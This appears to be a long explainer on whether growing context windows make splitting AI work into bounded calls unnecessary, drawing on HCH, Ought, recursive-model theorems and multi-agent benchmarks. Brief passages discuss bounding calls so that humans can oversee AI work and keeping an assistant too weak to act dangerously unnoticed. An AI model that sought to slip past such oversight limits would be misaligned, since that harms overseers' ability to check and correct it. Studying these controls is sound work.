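# Do ever-longer context windows make it unnecessary to split work into bounded calls?

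## Context windows, bounded calls and where the question comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. To write, the model takes in all the text so far, picks the next token, adds it to the end and repeats. Its context window is the most tokens it can take into account in one run, counting both the input and what it has written since. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 as 272,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words, roughly the length of *Moby-Dick*.

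Many tasks are too big for the context window, or would fill it and leave too little room for the work. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought sits in the same context as the input. A 300-page case file therefore leaves less room for reasoning than a single letter does.

The usual remedy is decomposition: splitting a task into subtasks, solving them in separate calls and combining the results. In a bounded call, the model gets a limited input and a limited budget, and returns a short result. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 3,000 contracts let the supplier raise prices. One call per contract can return a yes or no with the relevant clause, and a final call can then process these short results instead of the full contracts. The software that controls what input each call gets and how the results are combined is called a scaffold,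 or sometimes a harness.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces the idea to two operations. "Call" pauses the model's current context and opens a fresh one that holds only the subtask. "Return" discards the reasoning in the fresh context and passes only the answer back to the paused one. Calls can make further calls, so the computation may be very large while each context stays short.

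Context windows have grown a great deal and are still growing. A large enough window should make it unnecessary to split work if small windows were the only reason to do so. The answer therefore depends on why the calls were limited in the first place. The proposal that first raised the question in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their operators want) applied the limits to people.

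### HCH and its time budget

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. In an early version of the definition, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines having a few days to answer a question. He can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He also has an oracle, which takes any other question and immediately gives the answer he would have reached by the same process, with a few days and an oracle to consult. To learn whether white wins from a chess position, he could go through white's possible moves and ask the oracle about the position after each one. Those questions break up in the same way, until they concern checkmates that he can judge at a glance.

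Christiano named the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post he had first published in 2016. A man called Hugh can put questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. (The name is a recursive acronym: the last H in HCH stands for HCH itself.) The arrangement makes progress when each Hugh answers what he can and divides what he can't, but not if every Hugh merely passes his question along. A commenter gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that the top Hugh can't prove but could if he had three lemmas. He asks for each lemma separately, and the copy who gets the first may ask for three smaller ones. The copies communicate only up and down the tree, and the commenter noted that they might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

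The post doesn't specify how long each Hugh has. Readers soon treated the time as adjustable, and one asked Christiano what a modest version could do, with one day of thinking per person, ten questions from each person to the level below, and ten levels. That tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work, though nobody in it works for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could pass around references to data they had not read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

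That exchange contains most of the later disagreement about bounded calls, which is over whether hard thinking can be divided into pieces that each fit into a day or whether some of it needs one mind to hold a great deal at once. Christiano himself thought each piece needed a minimum amount of time. In *Implementing our considered judgment* he concedes that his answers would be no good if he had a few seconds per question instead of a few days. A person needs time to ask how to approach a question and then to use the reply.

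Ought, a research organisation that tested decomposition on human participants, worked much nearer to that floor. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each worker 15 minutes. The workers can form a tree, as in HCH, or a chain in which each one improves the last one's partial answer and leaves notes for the next. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes an app for the chain version, with a strict limit of about ten minutes per person. The limit was part of the experimental design, and Ought lifted it where it served no purpose. The update also describes tree experiments in which "oracles" with unlimited budgets and full background information answered the subquestions that would have taught the researchers least about decomposition.

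### From minutes to tokens

A time limit also limits how much text a worker can read. Ought's example is a list of a million items, which nobody can take in within 15 minutes, so the scheme can't simply hand it to a worker. Ought's solution was to use pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data and that a worker can open or pass on unopened. Someone summarising a book would see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. (Recursive language models, a recent kind of scaffold, treat long prompts in much the same way.) Ought wanted the visible part of the workspace to have a fixed size, whatever form the workspace took.

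Christiano later loosened the isolation between workers in HCH. His "strong HCH" lets them talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory, according to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu thought this might answer the calculus objection, because knowledge could build up in the memory while workers came and went like ants in a colony, but he admitted he was confused about how it would work in detail.

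When the worker is a language model, limiting time is nearly the same as limiting text, because the model reasons by writing tokens and a longer chain of thought uses up more of the context window. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the burden on a model by the length of its longest single context, including both input and reasoning. The context window limits how much one worker can read and think through before it has to answer or delegate, as the 15-minute limit did for Ought's workers.

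A model fits the scheme better than a person does in one respect, because it can stop completely while it waits for an answer. Hugh's clock has to stop while he waits, or the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's few minutes. But a real person goes on thinking while the clock is stopped. Ought preferred to replace the waiting worker with a new one who carried on from written notes, although this lost whatever else the first worker had in mind. A model's context can be stored while the calls below it run, and the model can then resume where it stopped.

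In other respects the analogy is loose. Hugh's limit is a design choice, set at different times to a few days, one day and 15 minutes. If every Hugh had a year, the result would still be HCH. A model's maximum window, by contrast, is a technical limit that depends on how its developers built and trained it and on the machines it runs on. Zhang and colleagues expect windows to keep getting longer as all of these improve.

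A model's performance can also decline before its context window is full. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives the example of Vending Bench, a test in which a model has to run a small vending-machine business at a profit. Models sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before their windows are full. Researchers call the decline in performance as the input grows "context rot". The practical limit is the usable context, the length up to which a model still does a given task well, which is often shorter than the advertised window.

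### Capacity, cost and oversight

There are three different reasons to put a bound on a call, and arguments about long contexts often run them together.

One reason to split work into bounded calls is that a model can take in only so much at once. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues used questions about collections of 1,000 documents, which total between six and eleven million tokens. GPT-5 cannot take in such a collection in one call, so somebody has to decide which parts to give it.

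Another reason for bounded calls is the amount of computation long contexts require. In a transformer, the standard design for a language model, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Short tasks were also more practical in the human version, because training a model on examples of people thinking takes a very large number of examples, and it is far easier to collect a billion samples of ten-minute work than a billion samples of three-year work.

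The last is oversight, since somebody may need to check what the call did, and people read slowly. At 250 words a minute, one pass through a full GPT-5 window takes nearly 14 hours. In Zhu's account of Christiano's plan, the first AI assistant gets only a limited time to reflect on each question, so that it stays too weak to do anything dangerous that its human overseer couldn't recognise as dangerous. More memory doesn't remove the need for this limit, because the designers chose it when they could have let the assistant think for longer.

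A longer window directly removes only the capacity reason for splitting work. It doesn't lower the price of a token or speed up the person who reads the transcript. It may well have indirect effects, since the engineering that lengthens windows can also make tokens cheaper, and a model that can read everything might help people check transcripts. Those effects need separate evidence, because a longer window doesn't by itself show that they occur.

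### How the work grows with the input

Whether a model has the capacity for a task depends on more than the number of tokens, because different tasks on the same text can require very different amounts of work. For example, to find one customer's phone number in a list of *n* customer records, a model has to locate one record, however long the list is. To count the customers who complained about delivery, it has to judge all *n* records. To find every pair of records that seem to describe the same person, it has to compare each record with every other, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about *n*²/2.

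| Task | How the work grows | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one customer | constant | 1 relevant record | 1 relevant record |
| Count a category | linear | 1,000 judgments | 10,000 judgments |
| Find matching pairs | quadratic | 499,500 comparisons | 49,995,000 comparisons |

(If a match means identical spelling, a program can sort the list and find the duplicates with far less effort. The quadratic figure applies when each comparison takes judgment, as with a misspelt name and an old address.)

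Zhang and colleagues built their tests around this distinction, on the hypothesis that how much context a model can use depends on the task. For the constant case, they hid one phrase or number in unrelated text, and GPT-5 did well even as the text grew. For the linear case, they used OOLONG, a benchmark in which the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. GPT-5 scored 44 percent with inputs of 131,000 tokens, less than half its window. For the quadratic case, they wrote a variant, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the model has to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. The input was only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window, and GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the right pairs it found with how many of its pairs were right. These are one model's scores from 2025, and OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so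 the exact scores shouldn't carry much weight. But GPT-5 failed almost completely on OOLONG-Pairs with seven-eighths of its window empty, so a lack of space in the window was not the cause.

The same distinction determines how well a task splits. Counting splits easily because ten calls can take 100 records each and the scaffold can add up the ten results. Finding matching pairs is harder to split. If each of the ten calls searches only its own block of 100 records, together they cover about a tenth of the possible pairs and miss every match across blocks. To cover every pair, the scaffold has to combine each block with each of the other nine, which takes 45 calls of 200 records and reads the whole list nine times. A single long context avoids the rereading, if the model can actually make half a million comparisons within it.

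There are three views on where this leads. Some people expect growing context windows and longer chains of thought to make decomposition unnecessary, since they see it as a workaround for models that could not hold enough context. Others expect bounded calls to remain necessary because cost, reliability and oversight will still impose limits when context capacity no longer does. A third group expects work to still be split, but thinks models will replace hand-built scaffolds in deciding when to divide a task and what context to give each part.

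## The case that longer contexts will absorb decomposition

The view that long contexts will make decomposition unnecessary owes a good deal to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin.

In chess, researchers had spent years encoding what people understand about the game. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search instead, and those researchers dismissed it as brute force. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first each time and pleases the researcher,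 but then progress levels off and a method that uses more computation overtakes it. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

Readers apply the essay to scaffolds, though it doesn't mention language models. A scaffold usually contains somebody's theory of how to do a task, such as having one call make a plan, another carry it out, and another look for mistakes. That is human knowledge of the kind Sutton describes, so the scaffold should help for a while, but a better model given the whole problem should eventually outperform it.

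Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, said in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that "the ideal harness is no harness". Engineers used to build complex harnesses that called GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained models to reason at length by themselves. These models did better when given only the question, and Brown said the old harnesses often made their results worse. He expects better models to make today's harnesses unnecessary too. When people began testing models on Pokémon games, he opposed building a harness to help OpenAI's o3, preferring to let it do badly and wait for a better model. He grants that harnesses help today, but he advises developers not to spend six months on something they may throw away in six months.

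Brown's example does show a scaffold becoming obsolete. But the systems in that example made many calls because the model reasoned poorly in a single call. A model that reasons better may still need to split an input of ten million tokens.

That view depends on longer windows, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is confident about them. In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he equated Sutton's lesson with his own 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis that clever techniques matter much less than computing power, data and a few other basics. Patel asked how a model could match an employee who has spent six months learning a job. Amodei replied that a million tokens is already days or weeks of human reading, and that "there's nothing preventing longer contexts from working". He described training models on longer contexts and finding the memory to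 serve them as engineering problems.

Patel objected that windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by 2023 and then stayed in roughly that range for two years. He added that people report worse performance with much longer contexts. Amodei said this may happen because developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones. If he is right, context rot is largely a training defect that developers can fix. But he was talking about learning on the job, and he didn't predict that people would stop dividing work.

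Subquadratic, a company that sells long-context models, goes further in its launch post of 2 December 2026, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, which advertises a window of four million tokens. The post treats retrieving passages, summarising them and looping over the text as responses to one architectural limitation, which the company says its product removes. The post is a sales pitch, but it includes a serious argument that people who select or compress the input risk losing information "before the model knows whether it needs it".

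### What goes missing at a boundary

The best-known example comes from *Don't Build Multi-Agents* by Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan imagines an agent building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The agent assigns the background and pipes to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and draws something that looks like Super Mario. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

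Sending both sub-agents the original request prevents the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background may still come back in clashing visual styles, because neither sub-agent can see what the other is drawing. Their numbers can also conflict. One sub-agent might leave gaps 100 pixels high while the other makes the bird rise 120 pixels with each flap. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they make the game unplayable. Both sub-agents followed their instructions, which didn't cover how the two numbers should fit together.

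Yan draws two rules from this. Agents should share their full working, since a summary or a single message leaves too much out, and developers should remember that every action contains unstated decisions. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. Yan's default is to have one agent do the whole task in one continuous context. For tasks that overflow it, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history, which he admits is hard to get right. The compressed history also leaves things out, which is the problem he wanted to avoid.

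Yan's example is invented, but such conflicts are common. O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering* reports that Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, and attributes 36 percent of failures to misalignment between agents. That figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

A single run can also lose information if it has to drop old material to make room. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need, so irreversibly discarding some can cause a failure much later. Anthropic therefore keeps the complete record of a run outside the context window, where the model can reread any part of it. This somewhat weakens the case against splitting, because a hand-off doesn't have to destroy information if the receiver can consult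 the original, as Ought's workers could by opening a pointer. But the receiver still has to suspect that something is missing, and the sub-agent drawing the pipes has no particular reason to ask how high the bird jumps.

### The formal argument and its condition

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the point into mathematics. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents would pass on if they divided the work. The agents produce *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness, so *M* can't contain anything about *Y* that *C* lacks:

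*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory.

The same goes for error rates. Suppose an agent answers from the messages *M* as accurately as they allow. An agent with the full context *C* could write those messages itself, apply the first agent's rule to them and get the same answers. So the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

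All this assumes that the model makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela represent a real model's grasp of a long or noisy context as a degraded version of *C*, and the theorem doesn't rank that version against *M*. If ten calls each read a tenth of a file carefully, a final call may well get more information from their notes than it would have from the whole file.

The theorem also doesn't account for the work of reasoning. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a note that lists them adds no information in the technical sense, but it still helps a reader who would otherwise have to find them. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related theorem for agents that all start with the same evidence. It notes that communication can't give these agents new information but is one way to apply more computation to what they have. It takes experiments to determine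 whether communication works better than letting one model think longer.

Cognition has since found a case where withholding context helps. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a second agent that reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58 percent of them severe. The coder, whose context includes what the user wants, then decides which bugs to act on. The company got the best results when the reviewer started with none of the coder's context. Yan's explanation is that the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question things the coder accepted from a mistaken user, and that the coder suffers from context rot after hours of work. This result seems to conflict with his earlier rule about sharing everything, though the figures are a vendor's for its own product.

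### Dividing a problem inside one context

A model can decompose a problem, in the everyday sense, within a single call. If asked where a film's director went to university and who founded that university, it can plan in its chain of thought to identify the director, then the university, then the founder, and work through those steps in order. Because there is no hand-off between calls, every doubt and discarded alternative stays in view. If the founder turns out not to exist, the model can look back and find that the director's identity was uncertain all along.

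Tran and Kiela tested almost exactly this contrast. They gave questions that require several linked facts, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, to four models, which were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens in one chain. In the "sequential" arrangement, a planner broke the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn with an equal share of the budget, and a last call combined their messages. The study also included debates, where two agents answered and then criticised each other, and ensembles, where several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all the models and both benchmarks.

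| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A budget of 100 tokens leaves no room for useful reasoning in any arrangement. At the two larger budgets, the single agent beats the sequential arrangement by about four points. This comparison is the most relevant here because the two differ mainly in whether the steps share a context. Tran and Kiela also examined 1,175 MuSiQue questions one by one, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the sequential arrangement was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the sequential agents' reasoning but not in their final answer. The single agent lost the right answer in the same way in nine of the 72, so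 one continuous context reduces this kind of loss but doesn't eliminate it.

They also damaged the context to see when the theorem's condition would fail. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70 percent the sequential arrangement was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is probably closest to what happens in a long document, made both perform worse, but the single agent stayed ahead.

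This is good evidence that hand-offs do some harm when the whole problem fits easily in one context. We can't infer much from it about very long contexts, because the questions are short and the largest budget is 10,000 tokens.

The broader evidence points partly the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found that many had compared a group of agents with a single answer from a single model, although the group used far more computation. The group had beaten that single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them its advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, one answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, compared with 71.5 percent for a debate among five agents and 74.7 percent for a simple vote among five answers. Such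 results are strong evidence against agents that talk to one another, but they don't favour putting everything into one long context, because five answers and a vote are five separate calls.

### Training the whole run

When one run does a whole task, a developer can reward the final result, and training then adjusts every step that led to it, including how the model divided the problem and what it wrote down for later. In a hand-built scaffold, training can improve each call, but the hand-offs between calls stay as a person designed them.

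Yan's first essay gives a small example from code editing. In 2024 many models were bad at editing code, so developers had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misinterpreted slight ambiguities in the description. By mid-2025 a single model more often did both jobs in one action, so there was no intermediate description to misread. Subquadratic makes the same argument at a much larger scale. It says its form of attention needs less compute, which lets it train directly on sequences of several million tokens.

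But developers can also train a group of calls together and reward the group's result. Yan reports in his 2026 post that Devin can now split a large job among other Devins and coordinate them. The managing Devins tend to give overly detailed instructions and to write as if their sub-agents had the same context. The sub-agents don't pass on discoveries unless Cognition works to make them. Yan attributes these problems to models rarely having been trained on tasks where such messages mattered, and he expects the next generation to do better. If he is right, single runs have an advantage partly because developers trained them first.

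### Whether the bitter lesson counts against splitting

Sutton lists "multiple agents", along with space, objects and symmetries, among the things people should stop building into AI systems. His criticism fairly applies to a scaffold with a fixed planner, coder and critic, because people designed its structure. He wants systems to find good approximations themselves, and says the search for them "should be by our methods, not by us". A model that has learned when to open a fresh context for a subtask, using something like the "call" and "return" operations of Yang and colleagues, would satisfy him on this point at least as well as a model that gets everything in one sequence because its developers arranged it that way.

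Search also works by splitting one problem into a huge number of small ones. The chess program that beat Kasparov, Sutton's first example, breaks up a position move by move, as Christiano did with his oracle. This split follows from the rules of the game and works with any amount of computing power, unlike a typical scaffold such as "plan, write, criticise", which is one person's idea of how to do a job.

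Sutton's standard is that a method should keep improving as computation grows, and whether one long context does so better than many calls is an empirical question. Tran and Kiela's figures weigh slightly against the single context. Between 1,000 and 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent gained less than one point, while the ensemble gained nearly nine and almost caught up. However, Tran and Kiela capped the budget without making the models use all of it, so the single agent may have stopped early.

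Sutton offers little support for the long-context argument. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel's 2025 interview with him, he calls it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous computation but also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Brown doesn't expect everything to end up in one context. Liu's notes on Brown's Stanford guest lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, compare reasoning models to the search that transformed poker and Go programs, and list combining several samples among the ways to spend more computation on an answer. In the Latent Space interview, when he was leading OpenAI's multi-agent team, Brown complained that most earlier work on multiple agents relied on hand-made rules and went against the bitter lesson. He hoped that billions of AIs,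 cooperating and competing over a long period, would build something like a civilisation. Anthropic likewise warns developers that harnesses become outdated as models improve, and in the same post says it expects Claude to need "many brains and many hands".

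## The case that bounded calls remain necessary

People who expect bounded calls to last make three practical claims. Short contexts take less compute, because the model attends to less earlier text for each token it writes. Work is more reliable when each call contains only what its subtask needs, without distractions or old mistakes. Bounded calls also make work easier to oversee, because a person can check a short question and its answer more easily than a million-token transcript.

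All three claims are empirical, and better models or lower prices could change the answer. A mathematical argument also supports bounded calls, and it doesn't depend on prices or on any particular model. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues prove that a model can carry out computations exponentially longer than any of its contexts, if it can call itself on subtasks to any depth.

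### A stack of contexts

In the recursive model, a "call" pauses one context (the parent) and opens another (the child) for a subtask. A "return" sends only the child's answer back to the parent. Every context uses the same model.

A child can open a child of its own, so the contexts form a stack, and the model can read only the top one. Local space is the length of the longest context, and global space is the total length of all the contexts on the stack. If a stack holds contexts of 400, 300 and 200 tokens, its local space is 400 tokens and its global space is 900. Only the local space has to fit in the window, because the software can keep suspended contexts in ordinary storage.

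Let *n* be the length of the input and *S*(*n*) the local space, with *S*(*n*) ≥ *n* so that a context has room for the input. The main result, Theorem 1, is that for every yes-or-no problem an ordinary computer can solve in 2^O(*S*(*n*)) steps, there is a recursive model that solves it with local space O(*S*(*n*)). (The O means "up to a constant factor".) A single chain of thought may need an exponentially longer context for the same problem.

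### How the proof works

The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules for what to write and where to move next.

A chain of thought can carry out a computation of 2²⁰ steps (about a million) by writing a token for each step, or about a million tokens in all. The recursive version keeps no such record and works out each fact about an earlier step when it needs it. Suppose the model needs the contents of cell 37 after step 900,000. It first makes a call to find where the head was just before that step. If the head was at another cell, cell 37 didn't change, so the model makes a call to find its contents after step 899,999. If the head was at cell 37, the model makes calls to find the machine's state and the symbol it read, then looks up in the table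 what it wrote. Each call leads to calls about an earlier step, until they reach step zero, when the tape contains only the input.

Each context therefore needs only the input, a step number, a cell number and a few short answers. A number up to 2²⁰ takes about 20 binary digits, so the bookkeeping takes about 20 tokens, up to a constant factor. Going from 2²⁰ to 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, adds only ten digits to each number but makes the chain of thought about a thousand times longer.

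However, a million tokens is an upper limit for the single chain. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a transformer does more than one step's worth of work per token. By the bounds that Yang and colleagues use, a chain of *S* tokens can solve any problem that takes about *S* steps, but none that needs many more than *S*² steps. These bounds therefore guarantee only that some million-step problems need a chain of roughly a thousand tokens. The gap is still exponential, but smaller than in the example.

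*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that few problems have a proven minimum chain-of-thought length. It cites proofs that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for multiplying numbers, finding a median, or telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. These proofs apply to a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) develops bounds of this kind and shows that they are close to the best possible.

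### Recursion compared with summarisation

A model can also fit long reasoning into a short context without recursion, by working in one context and deleting what it no longer needs, as compaction does. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this. The model marks where a piece of reasoning begins and where its answer begins, and the software deletes the reasoning and keeps the answer. On logical formulas with ten variables, this cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. The model solved all the test formulas of that size, while a model that kept everything solved 73 percent.

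The same work includes a proof that a computation with *T* steps and *S* cells of memory needs O(*T*) tokens in total but a context of only O(*S*) tokens. A million-step computation that never uses more than 500 cells therefore fits in a context of perhaps a few thousand tokens, without separate calls.

Yang and colleagues prove in the later paper that no method that stays in one context can do better than this. A system whose only memory is a context of *S* tokens can retain only about *S* tokens at a time, whatever method it uses to select them.

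Recursion with a fixed number of levels can do exactly as much. The construction for this case has two levels. The upper context only starts workers, and each worker carries out a set number of steps and returns a summary, which becomes the prompt for the next worker. In practice this is a series of context resets, much like Ought's chain of people who each had ten minutes and left notes for the next. With a fixed number of levels, only that many contexts exist at once, so one context longer by the same factor could hold all of them. This applies to the ten-level version of HCH that Christiano discussed. In principle, one worker with room for ten people's notes and three million years to work could do everything the tree does.

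Deep recursion can solve more problems because the stack acts as extra memory. If the number of levels can grow with the problem, the suspended contexts together can hold exponentially more than the window, even though the model reads only one at a time. The table shows what each method can solve with a context of length *S*, and the standard class of problems this gives when *S* can be any polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

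| Method | Limit with context *S* | Class with polynomial context |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | between about *S* and *S*² steps | P |
| Summarisation, or recursion of fixed depth | about *S* cells of memory | PSPACE |
| Recursion of any depth | 2^O(*S*) steps | EXPTIME |

The last two rows differ only if some problems in EXPTIME lie outside PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it, so deep recursion's advantage over summarisation depends on an assumption.

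More elaborate scaffolds don't raise the limit. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a "prover" proposes a proof and a "verifier" accepts it, rejects it or lists the gaps, which go to new provers. They show that no system of this general kind can solve more problems than plain call and return can with the same local space, as long as its tools aren't themselves more powerful. A developer may still have good practical reasons to add a verifier.

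All these results let the context grow with the input, while a real model has a fixed maximum. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that theorems of this type describe a family of ever-larger models, so they don't show what any single model can do. They prove that a system with a fixed window can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical if it reads its input once and summarises as it goes, because the summary can't grow with the strings. A different scaffold avoids this limit. The software feeds the start of the text to the model, adds each token the model generates to the end and drops the text's first token, so the window keeps cycling through the text. This system can do any computation that needs memory proportional to the length of the input, even with a window of two tokens. If the model can also read and write external memory, the system can compute anything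 a computer can.

This makes Theorem 1 harder to apply to a particular product. It also supports the broader case against relying on window size, because Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects what a system can compute more than the transformer does.

### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues also tested recursion in practice, first on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. They used puzzles from *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which turns logical formulas into short stories. In one, several scientists each decide whether to join a project, under conditions such as "either Alice joins or Carol does not".

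The recursive model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model fine-tuned on records of a standard backtracking algorithm. The model assumes, for instance, that Alice joins, and calls itself with that assumption. If the conditions now contradict each other, the child call returns "No" and the parent tries the opposite assumption. Fifteen yes-or-no decisions have 32,768 combinations, but the stack never needs to be much deeper than 15. Unlike under the plain call rule, every context repeated the original puzzle, and each parent kept a note of the question it had passed to its child.

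The training set contained only easy and medium puzzles, with at most 30 conditions. The test used 100 new puzzles at each level, including hard ones with 31 to 50 conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 65 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65 | 58 | 53 |
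| Recursive model (3B) | 98 | 95 | 64 |

We can't tell how much of this large gain came from recursion and how much from training. The recursive model was fine-tuned on this kind of puzzle, while the others got only a prompt with no worked examples. No model was fine-tuned on the same records written as one long chain for comparison.

The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model that Wei and colleagues tested, which got 89.4 percent of puzzles right overall. It scored 65.0 percent on hard puzzles that have no solution, and models generally did better on puzzles that have one. Across all hard puzzles, o4-mini therefore probably did at least as well as the recursive model, which scored 64 percent. That score comes from 100 puzzles, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, but it is still good for a model with three billion parameters.

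The second experiment, on 4×4 Go, is a much fairer test. An exact solver identified the positions where the player to move can force a win and those where that player is certain to lose. Proving a win requires finding one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, while proving a loss requires showing that every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. Each proof therefore contains smaller proofs about later positions.

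Yang and colleagues trained the same small transformer, with about three million parameters, on 80,000 of these proofs in three formats. The chain-of-thought version kept the whole proof in one transcript. The PENCIL version deleted each smaller proof once it was finished and kept its result. The recursive version put each smaller proof in its own context.

| Result | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
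|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof right, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof right, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right verdict | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right verdict and valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The second row shows results for models trained on the shortest proofs and tested on the longest, which were about ten times as long on average. In the test behind the first two rows, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point, so these rows don't measure how mistakes build up. The verdict rows come from complete runs on 256 positions of the usual kind. All three versions nearly always got the verdict right, but the chain-of-thought version more often did so without a valid proof.

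Recursion did better on every measure, with the same data and the same number of training updates. But even the longest chain, at 16,356 tokens, would fill a small fraction of a modern context window. Theorem 1 is about computations too long for one context, and these fit in one, so the advantage must have come from how the models learned.

### What a model learns when it can see everything

In a follow-up study, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. For example, to evaluate "add 1 to the square of double 2", a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. One version could read the full record of the computation so far, while the other could read only the subproblem it was working on.

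When the test problems resembled the training problems, both versions became almost perfect, though the one with the full record needed more examples. A proof in the study explains this small difference by showing that a transformer can pick out the part of the full record that belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest, using only a constant factor more parameters. This fits Sutton's argument that a general method can find the right structure by itself.

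On longer problems, however, the recursive version was much more accurate. When the record was 25 to 50 percent longer than the training limit, the recursive version got 99.3 percent right and the full-record version got 24.5 percent. At more than five times the limit, the recursive version still got 76.4 percent, while the full-record version got 9.7 percent, about the same as guessing a digit.

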